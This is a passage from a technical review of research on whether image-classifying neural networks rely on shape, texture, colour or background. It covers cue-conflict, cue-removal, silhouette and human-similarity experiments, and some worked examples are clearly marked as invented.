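Other mistakes had nothing to do with shape. Some of the dragonfly errors seemed to come from colour and texture, and many others from the background. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the label changed between things with no obvious shape in common, such as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

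ImageNet-A can't show how common each kind of mistake is. It contains only photographs that fooled a ResNet-50. The team also allowed each pair of true and predicted labels to appear at most 15 times on the shortlist, so that a few confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, would not be heavily overrepresented.

The problem isn't specific to one network. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the photographs right, and the best vision transformer in the study got 28.2%. When Peychev and colleagues ran their program on the set, 801 of their 962 models scored below 30%, although accuracy rose quickly among models that did well on ordinary ImageNet. Even for the best models, the program could explain at most half of the errors. With most of the near-identical classes removed, there was a far larger share of mistakes that it couldn't explain.

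### Do images with the same wrong label share a texture?

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) noticed that ImageNet-A photographs with the same wrong label often had similar surfaces. For example, several photographs that a ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb" had much the same pattern, although none showed a honeycomb. The team thought texture might explain such errors in general, so they designed the Texture Association Value, a score for how strongly a model links a texture to a label.

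They began with 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "braided" and "fluffy", and recorded which ImageNet label the model gave each one. For texture i and label j, the score is

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P^{T}_{ij}\,(1-H^{T}_{i})\;P^{O}_{ij}\,(1-H^{O}_{j})$$

Pᵀ is the share of pictures of texture i that received label j, and Pᴼ is the share of all the pictures with label j that had texture i. The H terms are entropies, which measure how scattered the results are. Hᵀ is high if the model gives one texture many different labels, and Hᴼ is high if many textures lead to the same label. The score is therefore high only when a texture and a label go together almost exclusively. (The published formula doesn't show it, but the entropies need to be scaled to between 0 and 1 for this to work.)

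Suppose a model sees 1,000 pictures of spirals and labels 600 of them "coil", and 200 pictures of other textures also get that label. Pᵀ is then 0.6 and Pᴼ is 600 out of 800, or 0.75. If the scaled entropies are 0.2 for the texture and 0.3 for the label, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

The ResNet-50's strongest links included braided textures with "knot", spiralled ones with "coil" and waffled ones with "waffle iron". Some were less obvious, such as paisley with "apron". Stripes were strongly linked to "solar dish", so a network can associate a label for a dish with a pattern that has no round outline. The ResNet-50 also labelled more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, or about 7%, with over 96% confidence.

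These pictures show no objects, so a network can give a confident label without relying on an object's overall shape. Local shape is harder to rule out as a cause, because spirals are made of curves and polka dots are small discs. The network linked polka dots to "strainer", and it might have been responding to the round dots.

Hoak and colleagues assigned a texture to each real photograph by comparing the model's probabilities for the photograph with the scores for each texture and choosing the closest match. A class's "dominant" texture was the most frequent one among its photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, models were up to 67 percentage points more accurate when the picture had its class's dominant texture. On ImageNet-A, more than 90% of the photographs had some other texture. In up to 60%, the texture was the dominant one for the wrong label the model had chosen.

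Hoak and colleagues concluded that texture explains these errors, but their method makes this result likely whatever the cause. If a model labels a photograph "honeycomb" with 90% probability because of its yellow colour, its probabilities will closely match the scores for the "honeycombed" texture, which are also concentrated on "honeycomb". The method will then attribute a honeycombed texture to the photograph even if it has none. Because the method works out the texture from the model's answer, the texture will tend to match the label whether the label is right or wrong.

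A check with human judges only partly supports the method. Ten students chose the best of four textures for photographs from the ordinary ImageNet set, and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The students called some snakes "swirly", probably because of their coiled bodies, while the method labelled them "flecked". A stronger test would have people name the textures in the ImageNet-A photographs without help from the model, then check whether photographs with the same wrong label still shared a texture.

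### Finding a pattern and finding its cause

Even that test would leave some doubt, because audits look for patterns in errors without changing the pictures. A photograph with a honeycomb-like surface also has a colour, a background and an outline, and any of them could have produced the label. The same is true of the round objects in the bank-vault graph. A larger audit would better estimate how often the features and the errors occur together, but it would not separate the effects of features that nearly always appear together.

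Hendrycks and colleagues give one small example of how to separate the possible causes of an error. A network confidently labelled a photograph "banana", although it showed something else. When the team changed only the colours, the network labelled it correctly, so colour made the difference, at least for that photograph. A similar test for a lighthouse would change its outline while keeping its surface, or replace the surface while keeping the outline, and check when the network stops labelling it "bank vault".

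## Controlled experiments on shape and texture

Researchers have run tests like that one on other objects, mostly using networks trained on ImageNet, though apparently nobody has run it on a lighthouse. In a cue-conflict test, the picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and the researchers record which of the two the network names. In a cue-removal test, they take away the shape or the texture and measure how much accuracy falls.

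The two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same network. If a network can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur, removing the fur pattern may barely reduce its accuracy, even if it would classify by fur whenever the two conflicted.

### A cat with elephant skin

For the best-known cue-conflict test, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures, including one of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which gradually changes an image's pixels until a CNN's feature maps meet two conditions. The maps must resemble those for the cat photograph at each position, which keeps the cat's contours in place. Features must also occur together about as often as in a photograph of elephant skin, regardless of where in the picture they appear. The result is a cat's outline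 filled and surrounded with wrinkled grey skin.

A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. It labelled the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9%, and its next two most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

The team started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, clock, oven and truck. They used only photographs that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly, so wrong answers to the combined pictures couldn't be due to bad originals. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons.

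The result of the test is a number called the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Of the 1,280 pictures, 80 are excluded because their shape and texture come from the same category. Suppose a network classifies the other 1,200, and its answer matches the shape in 180, the texture in 620 and neither in 400. The calculation leaves out the 400, so the shape bias is 180 divided by 800, or 22.5%. These answer counts are invented, but the result is close to the real one for ResNet-50.

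| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The bank-vault labels also came from a ResNet-50, so these figures seem to be evidence that the steel caused them, rather than the circle. However, Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern with the same statistics across the whole picture as a texture. For man-made objects, they often used photographs of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. A "clock" texture could therefore be rows of round dials, and a network that labelled it correctly might be responding to the circles.

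The same team also removed texture by using silhouettes and edge drawings. People did much better than the CNNs on both. The team warned that this comparison may be unfair, because networks tend to fail on pictures that look very different from their training photographs. They used the combined pictures to try to avoid that problem.

BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose features each cover only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Patches that small can't contain the outline of a large object, so a network can do fairly well on ImageNet without using such outlines. This doesn't prove that an ordinary ResNet-50 ignores them.

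### Problems with the cue-conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues have three objections to the test. First, style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may be a response to those. Second, the new texture covers the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from the whole picture, so the texture's label gets more support than the shape's. Third, the human participants chose their answers by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette. This may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure, although the instructions were neutral.

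Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the cue-conflict pictures are hard to read. In one that combines a keyboard's shape with elephant skin, the keyboard is unrecognisable. When the researchers asked people to identify the shapes and textures, their agreement with each other was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People's 95.9% rate of choosing shape may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify.

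Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of the pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias depends on the list of permitted answers as well. When the ImageNet CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested could use any ImageNet label, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. When only the test's own categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

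Across categories, the networks' success at naming the shape in these pictures correlated with their success on edge drawings, but not with their success on silhouettes. The test may therefore compare texture mostly with local shape rather than global shape, and provide little evidence of whether a network registers a whole circle.

### Silhouettes, glass figurines and saw teeth

In the first of five experiments, Baker and colleagues avoided the background problem by putting the new texture only inside the object's outline, for instance filling the shape of a vase with the surface of a gong. They mainly tested VGG-19, an older CNN with 19 layers, and in some experiments they also tested the smaller AlexNet. The table shows how often the object's name was among VGG-19's top five labels in the first four experiments.

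| Pictures | Artifacts | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Glass figurines | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Outlines | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plain black silhouettes | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

With the filled silhouettes, the network's first choice matched the shape in five of the 40 pictures, the texture in four, and neither in the rest. Its top three labels for an aeroplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

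The difference between artifacts and animals was clearer when the team compared the probabilities of the two correct labels. The shape's label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 artifacts but only three of the 20 animals. If the kind of object made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in a thousand tries. The average probability of the shape's label was 17.9% for artifacts and 1.75% for animals.

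Towers, lighthouses, telescopes and bank vaults are all artifacts, so shape could plausibly have affected their labels. But a lack of artifacts doesn't explain the low shape bias in the cue-conflict test, since 11 of its 16 categories were artifacts.

Baker and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. A sofa can have any upholstery, while a leopard's coat varies little, so networks may learn to give surfaces less weight when identifying sofas. Animals also change their outline as they move. Many artifacts have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer, that a network can detect without processing the rest of the object.

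The glass figurines kept each object's shape but replaced its usual surface. Neither network's top label was correct for any of them, and many of the wrong labels were for glass or metal objects, such as "goblet", "water jug" and "can opener". VGG-19 labelled a glass grand piano "radio telescope" with a probability of 53%, ahead of "grand piano" at 21%. A grand piano's outline isn't circular, so a network can detect features it associates with a radio dish in an object that isn't a disc. VGG-19 failed on five more glass pianos of similar overall shape, which led the team to suspect that a local detail had produced the one partial success.

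Outlines drawn in thin black lines were no easier to classify. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" among its top five labels for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because a white page with black lines looks like an envelope with writing on it.

The networks did best on plain black silhouettes, but colour still had a large effect. VGG-19 recognised 20 of the 40 silhouettes in black on white, nine in red on white, and seven in white on black. When the cannon was red, "fire engine" appeared among the top five labels. People could easily recognise one black silhouette, a simplified bear drawn mostly with straight lines, but VGG-19 gave the labels "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". This led the team to suspect that the network used short stretches of contour but not how they fitted together.

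The researchers tested this idea in the fifth experiment with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. First they rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed its global shape but kept most of its local contours. VGG-19 still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six objects. People who saw the scrambled objects for one second named 23% of them. Then the researchers restored the original shapes and cut small saw teeth into the edges. People named 92% of these, while VGG-19 got none right.

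The reversal is the most direct evidence that a CNN can depend more on arcs and corners than on outlines, but it comes from six pictures and one old network. The saw teeth may also have misled the network by adding what looked like curly fur, since its top labels for these pictures included poodles and curly-coated retrievers. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have no access to global shape, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from such a small test.

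### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues compared several networks with 20 people on ordinary photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. The people saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose from an alphabetical list of names, which avoided the problem with the icons, or clicked "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a scrambled photograph by remembering the original.

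The team removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of a similar colour. This smooths out textures such as fur or brushed steel but leaves strong edges fairly sharp. They disrupted global and local shape with the 3-by-3 and 6-by-6 tile shuffles described earlier. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture removed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Colour removed |
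|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| ViT (a standard vision transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained with text) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The older ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and almost three quarters after the finer shuffle. The team therefore argues that CNNs of this kind depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. They suggest that the networks in the cue-conflict test may have responded to pieces of contour that style transfer copied along with the texture.

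The treatments weren't equally strong. By the team's measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, the team drew lines in the same places on unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the older ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with the tiles shuffled. So the lines caused a large part of the drop, although shuffling the tiles made it much worse. ConvNeXtV2 scored far higher with the lines alone (91%) but still fell to 35% with the tiles shuffled.

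The choice of photographs may have made texture look less important. For most categories, the team picked the photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. These probably contained plenty of evidence for the right label, so losing one kind would do little harm. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy without texture, well below the 80% above, probably in part because they had to tell similar breeds of dog apart. The finer shuffle still did more damage, leaving 24%. It was worse than the filter in 88% of the classes, although the treatments were just as unequal as in the earlier test.

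Comparing people and networks on the same altered photographs avoids this problem. After the finer shuffle, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 kept 28%, so people must have been using something the network was not. The 3-by-3 shuffle is less informative because it barely affected people. A large tile from a photograph can hold a whole face or wheel, which is enough to identify the object. The scrambled silhouettes had no such details, which may be why people found them much harder.

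A newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's score after the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%. The recipe uses longer training and alters the training photographs more, for example by erasing rectangles or pasting in pieces of other pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such alterations resemble their shuffling test. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on cut-up pictures.

The training data also mattered. The team trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and satellite images and repeated the tests. The medical networks differed most from the others when colour was removed, because stains and skin tones often help with a diagnosis, though it made no difference to chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite networks depended much more on texture than the others did, perhaps because fields and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above. They also lost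 a lot of accuracy without colour, but lost less than ordinary object classifiers when the tiles were shuffled.

The same network design can therefore learn to rely on different cues. The bank-vault network was trained on Places365, but none of these experiments used a network trained on that dataset. Rooms and streets contain repeated patterns, such as deposit boxes and windows, so a network trained on scenes might rely on texture more than one trained on ImageNet does.

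### Texture against shape at equal damage

Jiang and colleagues published the most direct reply to Burgert and colleagues in July 2026. They collected 800 photographs by the same procedure but tried to compare treatments that did equal damage. They removed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture as if it were printed on rubber, which avoids the false edges between tiles.

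To measure the damage, they described every photograph with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its light and dark patterns. They then calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

$$J = \frac{\text{spread between categories}}{\text{spread within categories}} \qquad \text{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

In a made-up example, J is 2.0 for the original photographs and 1.2 after blurring, which gives a Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0.4. The team blurred and warped the photographs by many different amounts and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values.

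All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier result.

Their method also has weaknesses. At one typical setting, the blur left 57% and 79% of the original score on two measures of shape, while warping left more than 80% on both measures of texture, so some of the accuracy lost to blur is probably due to damaged contours. The team also fitted the SDI scale to the same 800 photographs it used as the undamaged reference, with up to 512 numbers describing each one. That can make the original categories look better separated than they are, so an altered photograph may score lower simply because it differs from its original.

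Warping also keeps contours continuous, so many short arcs and corners may remain recognisable. If they do, the comparison is mainly between global shape and fine detail, and the two studies are easier to reconcile. A network that depended on fine detail, both short contours and surface pattern, would do badly after a 6-by-6 shuffle and worse under blur than under warping.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure shape and texture separately. They made shape-only pictures for ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture-only pictures for ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the correct label's position in the network's full ranking. A network that ranked the correct label first, second and hundredth for three pictures would score 1, 1/2 and 1/100, an average of about 0.50.

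The team then divided the texture score by the sum of the two scores, so 0.5 means no preference. A ResNet-50 scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network has no strong preference for texture. But the shape pictures and the texture pictures show different classes, so the test can't be used to determine which cue would decide the label of an object that has both.

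### Transformers and models that read text

Most of the newer models in these studies lose less accuracy when a cue is missing. But in the table above, the standard vision transformer does only about as well as the newer ResNet-50, so the transformer design doesn't explain the whole improvement. Jiang and colleagues also found large differences among transformers. At their typical blur setting, DeiT3 kept 93% of its accuracy, while a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet kept 73%, less than one of the CNNs did.

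Chatbots that accept images usually connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of these systems on the cue-conflict pictures. When the models chose from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74% and averaged 62%. When they wrote short descriptions instead, the average was 64%. CLIP on its own scored about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-4V was an outlier, with a stronger preference for texture. All of these systems are at least two years old.

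Adding a language model to the encoder changed the shape bias by less than ten percentage points in either direction, and often by less than five. The encoder therefore seems to account for much of the preference.

A user can also change the preference by rewording the question. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote prompts that asked, for example, for the main shape in the picture or for its texture. They also used a language model to write new prompts and revise them based on the resulting accuracy and shape bias. Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. People's shape bias is much higher, at 96%. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape. These results suggest that the models keep information about both cues, and that the prompt affects which one they use.

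These percentages come from the same flawed cue-conflict pictures. Using their own pictures, Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP (an open copy of CLIP) and DINOv2 (an image model trained without labels). In the cue-conflict test, two of the three OpenCLIP versions showed no statistically clear preference for shape.

According to Gavrikov and colleagues, the only models known at the time to match people's shape bias were image generators adapted to classify pictures. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to generate pictures teaches a model the shapes of objects. They trained networks of one design to classify pictures, to model what pictures look like, or to do both in varying proportions. Networks that learned a mixture of the two had the highest shape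 bias. They also cite Wolff and colleagues (2026), who partly reproduced the generators' shape bias by blurring pictures before giving them to an ordinary classifier. A network can therefore show a high shape bias simply because its input lacks fine detail.

### What to expect from a round steel object

Suppose a scene classifier labels a photograph of a steel radio dish "bank vault". The experiments suggest three ways to edit the photograph, and how the label changes should depend on what caused it.

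| Edit | If the whole outline matters | If short contours matter | If the surface matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the steel with plaster | Label stays | Label stays | Label changes |
| Shuffle the picture in nine large tiles | Label changes | Label mostly stays | Label stays |
| Cut fine saw teeth into every edge | Label stays | Label changes | Label stays |

Each edit would need a control, because a network may drop a label simply when a picture looks strange. For the saw teeth, the control could be the same teeth on a real vault door. If the network also stopped recognising the door as a vault, the teeth would be either damaging a contour it relies on or adding a misleading one. Either would be evidence against the network responding to the whole outline.

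Taken at face value, the cue-conflict results of Geirhos and colleagues imply that the surface matters most. A ResNet-50 should then stop labelling the dish "bank vault" when it is made of plaster, and should give that label to square and round steel towers about equally often.

Based on the silhouette experiments of Baker and colleagues, short contours should matter for a dish because it is an artifact. The network should still label the dish a "bank vault" when its rim is broken into pieces, as long as the pieces are curved.

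Burgert and colleagues' results lead to the same prediction, but only if the tiles are not too small. The label should remain after a 3-by-3 shuffle and usually disappear after a 6-by-6 one. This assumes the ready-made Places365 network was trained in the older style, which is likely but not certain. With newer training, the 6-by-6 shuffle should affect the label less.

Colour might matter too. In the class-by-class results, the tam-tam (a large bronze gong), the coffeepot and the ladle were among the classes that depended unusually heavily on colour. The steel dish is already grey, so removing its colour would change little, but painting it red could change the label.

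If Jiang and colleagues are right, blurring the fine scratches and rivets should remove the "bank vault" label sooner than an equally damaging warp that makes the dish less round.

The cue-conflict results suggest that a newer image-text model would label images by shape somewhat more often than by texture. A model that responds to whole outlines should be less likely to label a lighthouse "bank vault", but it could still confuse a vault door with a radio dish, because both are discs from the front.

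## Comparisons with human judgements of similarity

Researchers can take the features a network computes before it produces a label, work out which pictures have similar features, and compare the result with people's judgements of similarity. If networks organise pictures by appearance more than people do, a radio dish and a vault door should be more similar in a network's features than in people's judgements.

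### Choosing the odd one out

In a common test, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out, which leaves the two they consider most similar. Whether they pair two pictures can depend on the third. Most people would probably pair a radio dish with a vault door if the third picture were a banana, but not if it were a brass telescope.

To calculate a network's odd one out among three pictures, researchers run each picture through the network and keep its features from just before the last layer. For each pair of pictures, they calculate the dot product by multiplying the matching features and adding up the products. They group the pair with the highest dot product, and the remaining picture is the odd one out.

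Here is an invented example with three features:

| | Roundness | Length | Use as an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio dish | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Vault door | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brass telescope | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The dot product is 9 for the dish and the door, 1 for the dish and the brass telescope, and 0 for the door and the brass telescope, so the brass telescope is the odd one out. Dividing the first two columns by 3 and multiplying the last by 3 changes the dot product to 9 for the dish and the brass telescope and 1 for the dish and the door, so the door becomes the odd one out. Both versions contain the same information about the pictures but weight it differently.

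Nobody can read a person's features in this way, so researchers estimate them from the choices. They give each object a list of random numbers, then adjust the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible. The similarity of objects i and j is the average probability of choosing them as the pair, over every possible third object k:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{m-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j}\frac{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}}{e^{y_i\cdot y_j}+e^{y_i\cdot y_k}+e^{y_j\cdot y_k}}$$

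Here m is the number of objects, yᵢ is the list of numbers for object i, and the dot stands for the dot product. The fraction is the softmax formula again, applied to three pairs instead of a list of labels.

### What people and networks group by

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare people with VGG-16. The human data were 4.7 million published choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. For the network, the team calculated 20 million choices from 24,102 pictures of the same objects. They already had the network's features, but they fitted lists of numbers to both sets of choices so that they could compare the two in the same form.

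The fitting procedure allowed no negative numbers and favoured lists with many zeros, which makes each position in the list (a dimension) easier to interpret. It kept 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension and judged whether it was mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear. They agreed about 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

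Semantic dimensions, such as being food, clearly dominated in people, while the network had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. The team found the same difference in four other networks, including a ResNet-50 and, to a lesser extent, CLIP.

People and VGG-16 often made the same choice based on different dimensions. For 10 million sets of three pictures, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time to find the one that mattered most to the choice. It was usually semantic for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16.

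VGG-16's visual dimensions included roundness, boxiness and tube shape, although it had the lowest shape bias of the four networks in the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues. A network can therefore have features that distinguish round things from others even if it rarely classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict.

It is less clear whether "roundness" here means closed outlines or just curved edges. The team edited some pictures, for instance to make a set of bottles curvier, and the relevant dimensions mostly changed as expected. But making a bottle curvier changes both its local contours and its outline, so this edit doesn't show which of the two matters.

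Other dimensions were less similar to human ones than they first appeared. One seemed to represent animals, but it had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. Another seemed to represent string but also included other things, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. Overall, the correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55.

Evidence also suggests that people and networks respond to different aspects of shape. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) altered objects in controlled ways. People's responses depended mainly on how many relations between parts had changed, while CNNs were equally sensitive to all the changes. Training networks on objects that differed only in such relations didn't make them more sensitive to relations in general.

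Mahner and colleagues' comparison may exaggerate the gap between people and VGG-16. Choosing the odd one out of three things gives people a reason to think about what the things are, whereas VGG-16's features come from a single pass through the network, which is more like recognising something at a glance. The team acknowledges that people might also rely mainly on visual features for quick recognition.

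### Close relatives and distant ones

Similarity judgements also show how a network organises things that are only distantly related. For example, a system that can identify hundreds of car models may still fail to capture that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles (Google DeepMind, 2025).

To test this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three images. Some sets came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and others tested the boundary between classes. The table shows how often networks matched the majority choice before and after the team adjusted them to be more like people. Random guessing would score 33%.

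| Pictures | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between classes | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A network can score higher than this because individuals often disagree with the majority.

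Before the adjustment, a vision transformer trained to classify pictures had the lowest score for broadly different categories, at 36%, barely better than guessing. Yet classifiers were among the best at the boundaries between classes.

The standard training procedure helps to explain this, because it adjusts the weights according to the probability of the correct label, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. If a network gives the correct label for a dog a probability of 10%, the penalty is the same whether the other 90% went to "wolf" or "toaster". Training rewards the network for separating dogs from everything else on the list, but does not directly reward it for placing dogs nearer to fish than to toasters. Likewise, a scene network receives the same penalty for labelling a lighthouse "bank vault" as for labelling it "water tower", if the probability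 of "lighthouse" is the same.

A larger network of the same kind probably wouldn't solve this. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that size and design had essentially no effect on how closely networks matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and training goal mattered much more. A linear transformation, which reweights and mixes existing features much like the change of weights in the telescope example, also improved the match considerably, so the networks must already have contained some of the missing information.

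The 2024 study used such a transformation to build a "teacher". The team took a large image model trained with text and fitted a transformation of its features to human odd-one-out choices. They then used the teacher's features to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, and drew sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained other networks to give the same probabilities as the teacher for the three possible pairs. The penalty for a mismatch was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

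$$D=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the other network's. In an invented example, the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.39. If training moves the network to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.04. The teacher's probabilities also reflect how unsure people were, so the network learns which choices are close.

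The adjusted networks grouped pictures more by kind. In one transformer, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after the adjustment they were closer to other animals. When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an adjusted network with an unadjusted one on cases where the two gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with the adjusted one.

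The change also improved ordinary classification. The team gave networks one labelled example of each class and tested them on ten collections, including Places365. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, where many errors are confusions between unrelated things, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This suggests that poor organisation of distant categories contributes to such errors, but the accuracy figures don't show which mistakes disappeared. The adjustment's effect on the bank vault errors is also hard to predict. Given pictures of a lighthouse, a bank vault and a lizard, many people would group the first two because both are buildings or parts of buildings. Training on such choices could bring those two categories closer together.

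The weakness isn't limited to older classifiers. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that accept images. Both models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unadjusted networks, but did substantially worse than the adjusted ones.

### A mug shaped like a cow

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that networks group things by their looks. For *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) made nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an object, and a version of the object that looked like the animal (for example, a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug).

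The cow mug belongs with the mug if the pictures are grouped by animacy (whether something is a living animal), and with the cow if they are grouped by animal appearance. The team correlated both patterns with the way people arranged all 27 pictures on a screen, and with the similarities between the networks' scores in the last layer.

| | Animal appearance | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.66 |
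| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

People considered both, with a preference for animacy. The networks' scores followed animacy and showed no relation to animal appearance.

In brain scans, by contrast, activity in a region of the visual cortex involved in recognising objects reflected whether something looked like an animal more than whether it was one, even when people had to report whether the picture showed a living animal. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, measured electrical activity in the brain and found that the first response to objects that look like animals was very similar to the response to animals. Signals that reflected what the objects were came later and were weaker. People can therefore make considered judgements based on meaning even when their early visual responses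 reflect appearance.

In this experiment, "appearance" means looking like an animal, with features such as eyes and limbs. But a cow mug also looks like a mug, and Bracci and colleagues note that the two share low-level shape and texture. When the team compared the pictures pixel by pixel, the lookalikes were more similar to their matching objects than to other objects, but not reliably more similar to their matching animals than to other animals. A network that responded only to simple visual features might therefore also group the cow mug with the mug.

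That doesn't fully explain why the networks also grouped the cow mug with kettles and earrings. Surface texture could be one reason, since animals have fur or feathers and most of these objects don't. However, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, tested a network trained on pictures with altered textures. This training usually makes networks rely more on shape, but the network still grouped the lookalikes with objects.

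The training labels are a better explanation. A network trained on ImageNet must label a mug correctly however it is decorated. Eyes on a mug don't help with that, so training does little to make them affect the score.

Duyck and colleagues showed how much labels matter by retraining the last two layers of AlexNet. In one version, they labelled lookalikes as animals, and in another as objects. They then measured the average distance between the groups in 99 new pictures:

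| Network | Lookalikes to animals | Lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
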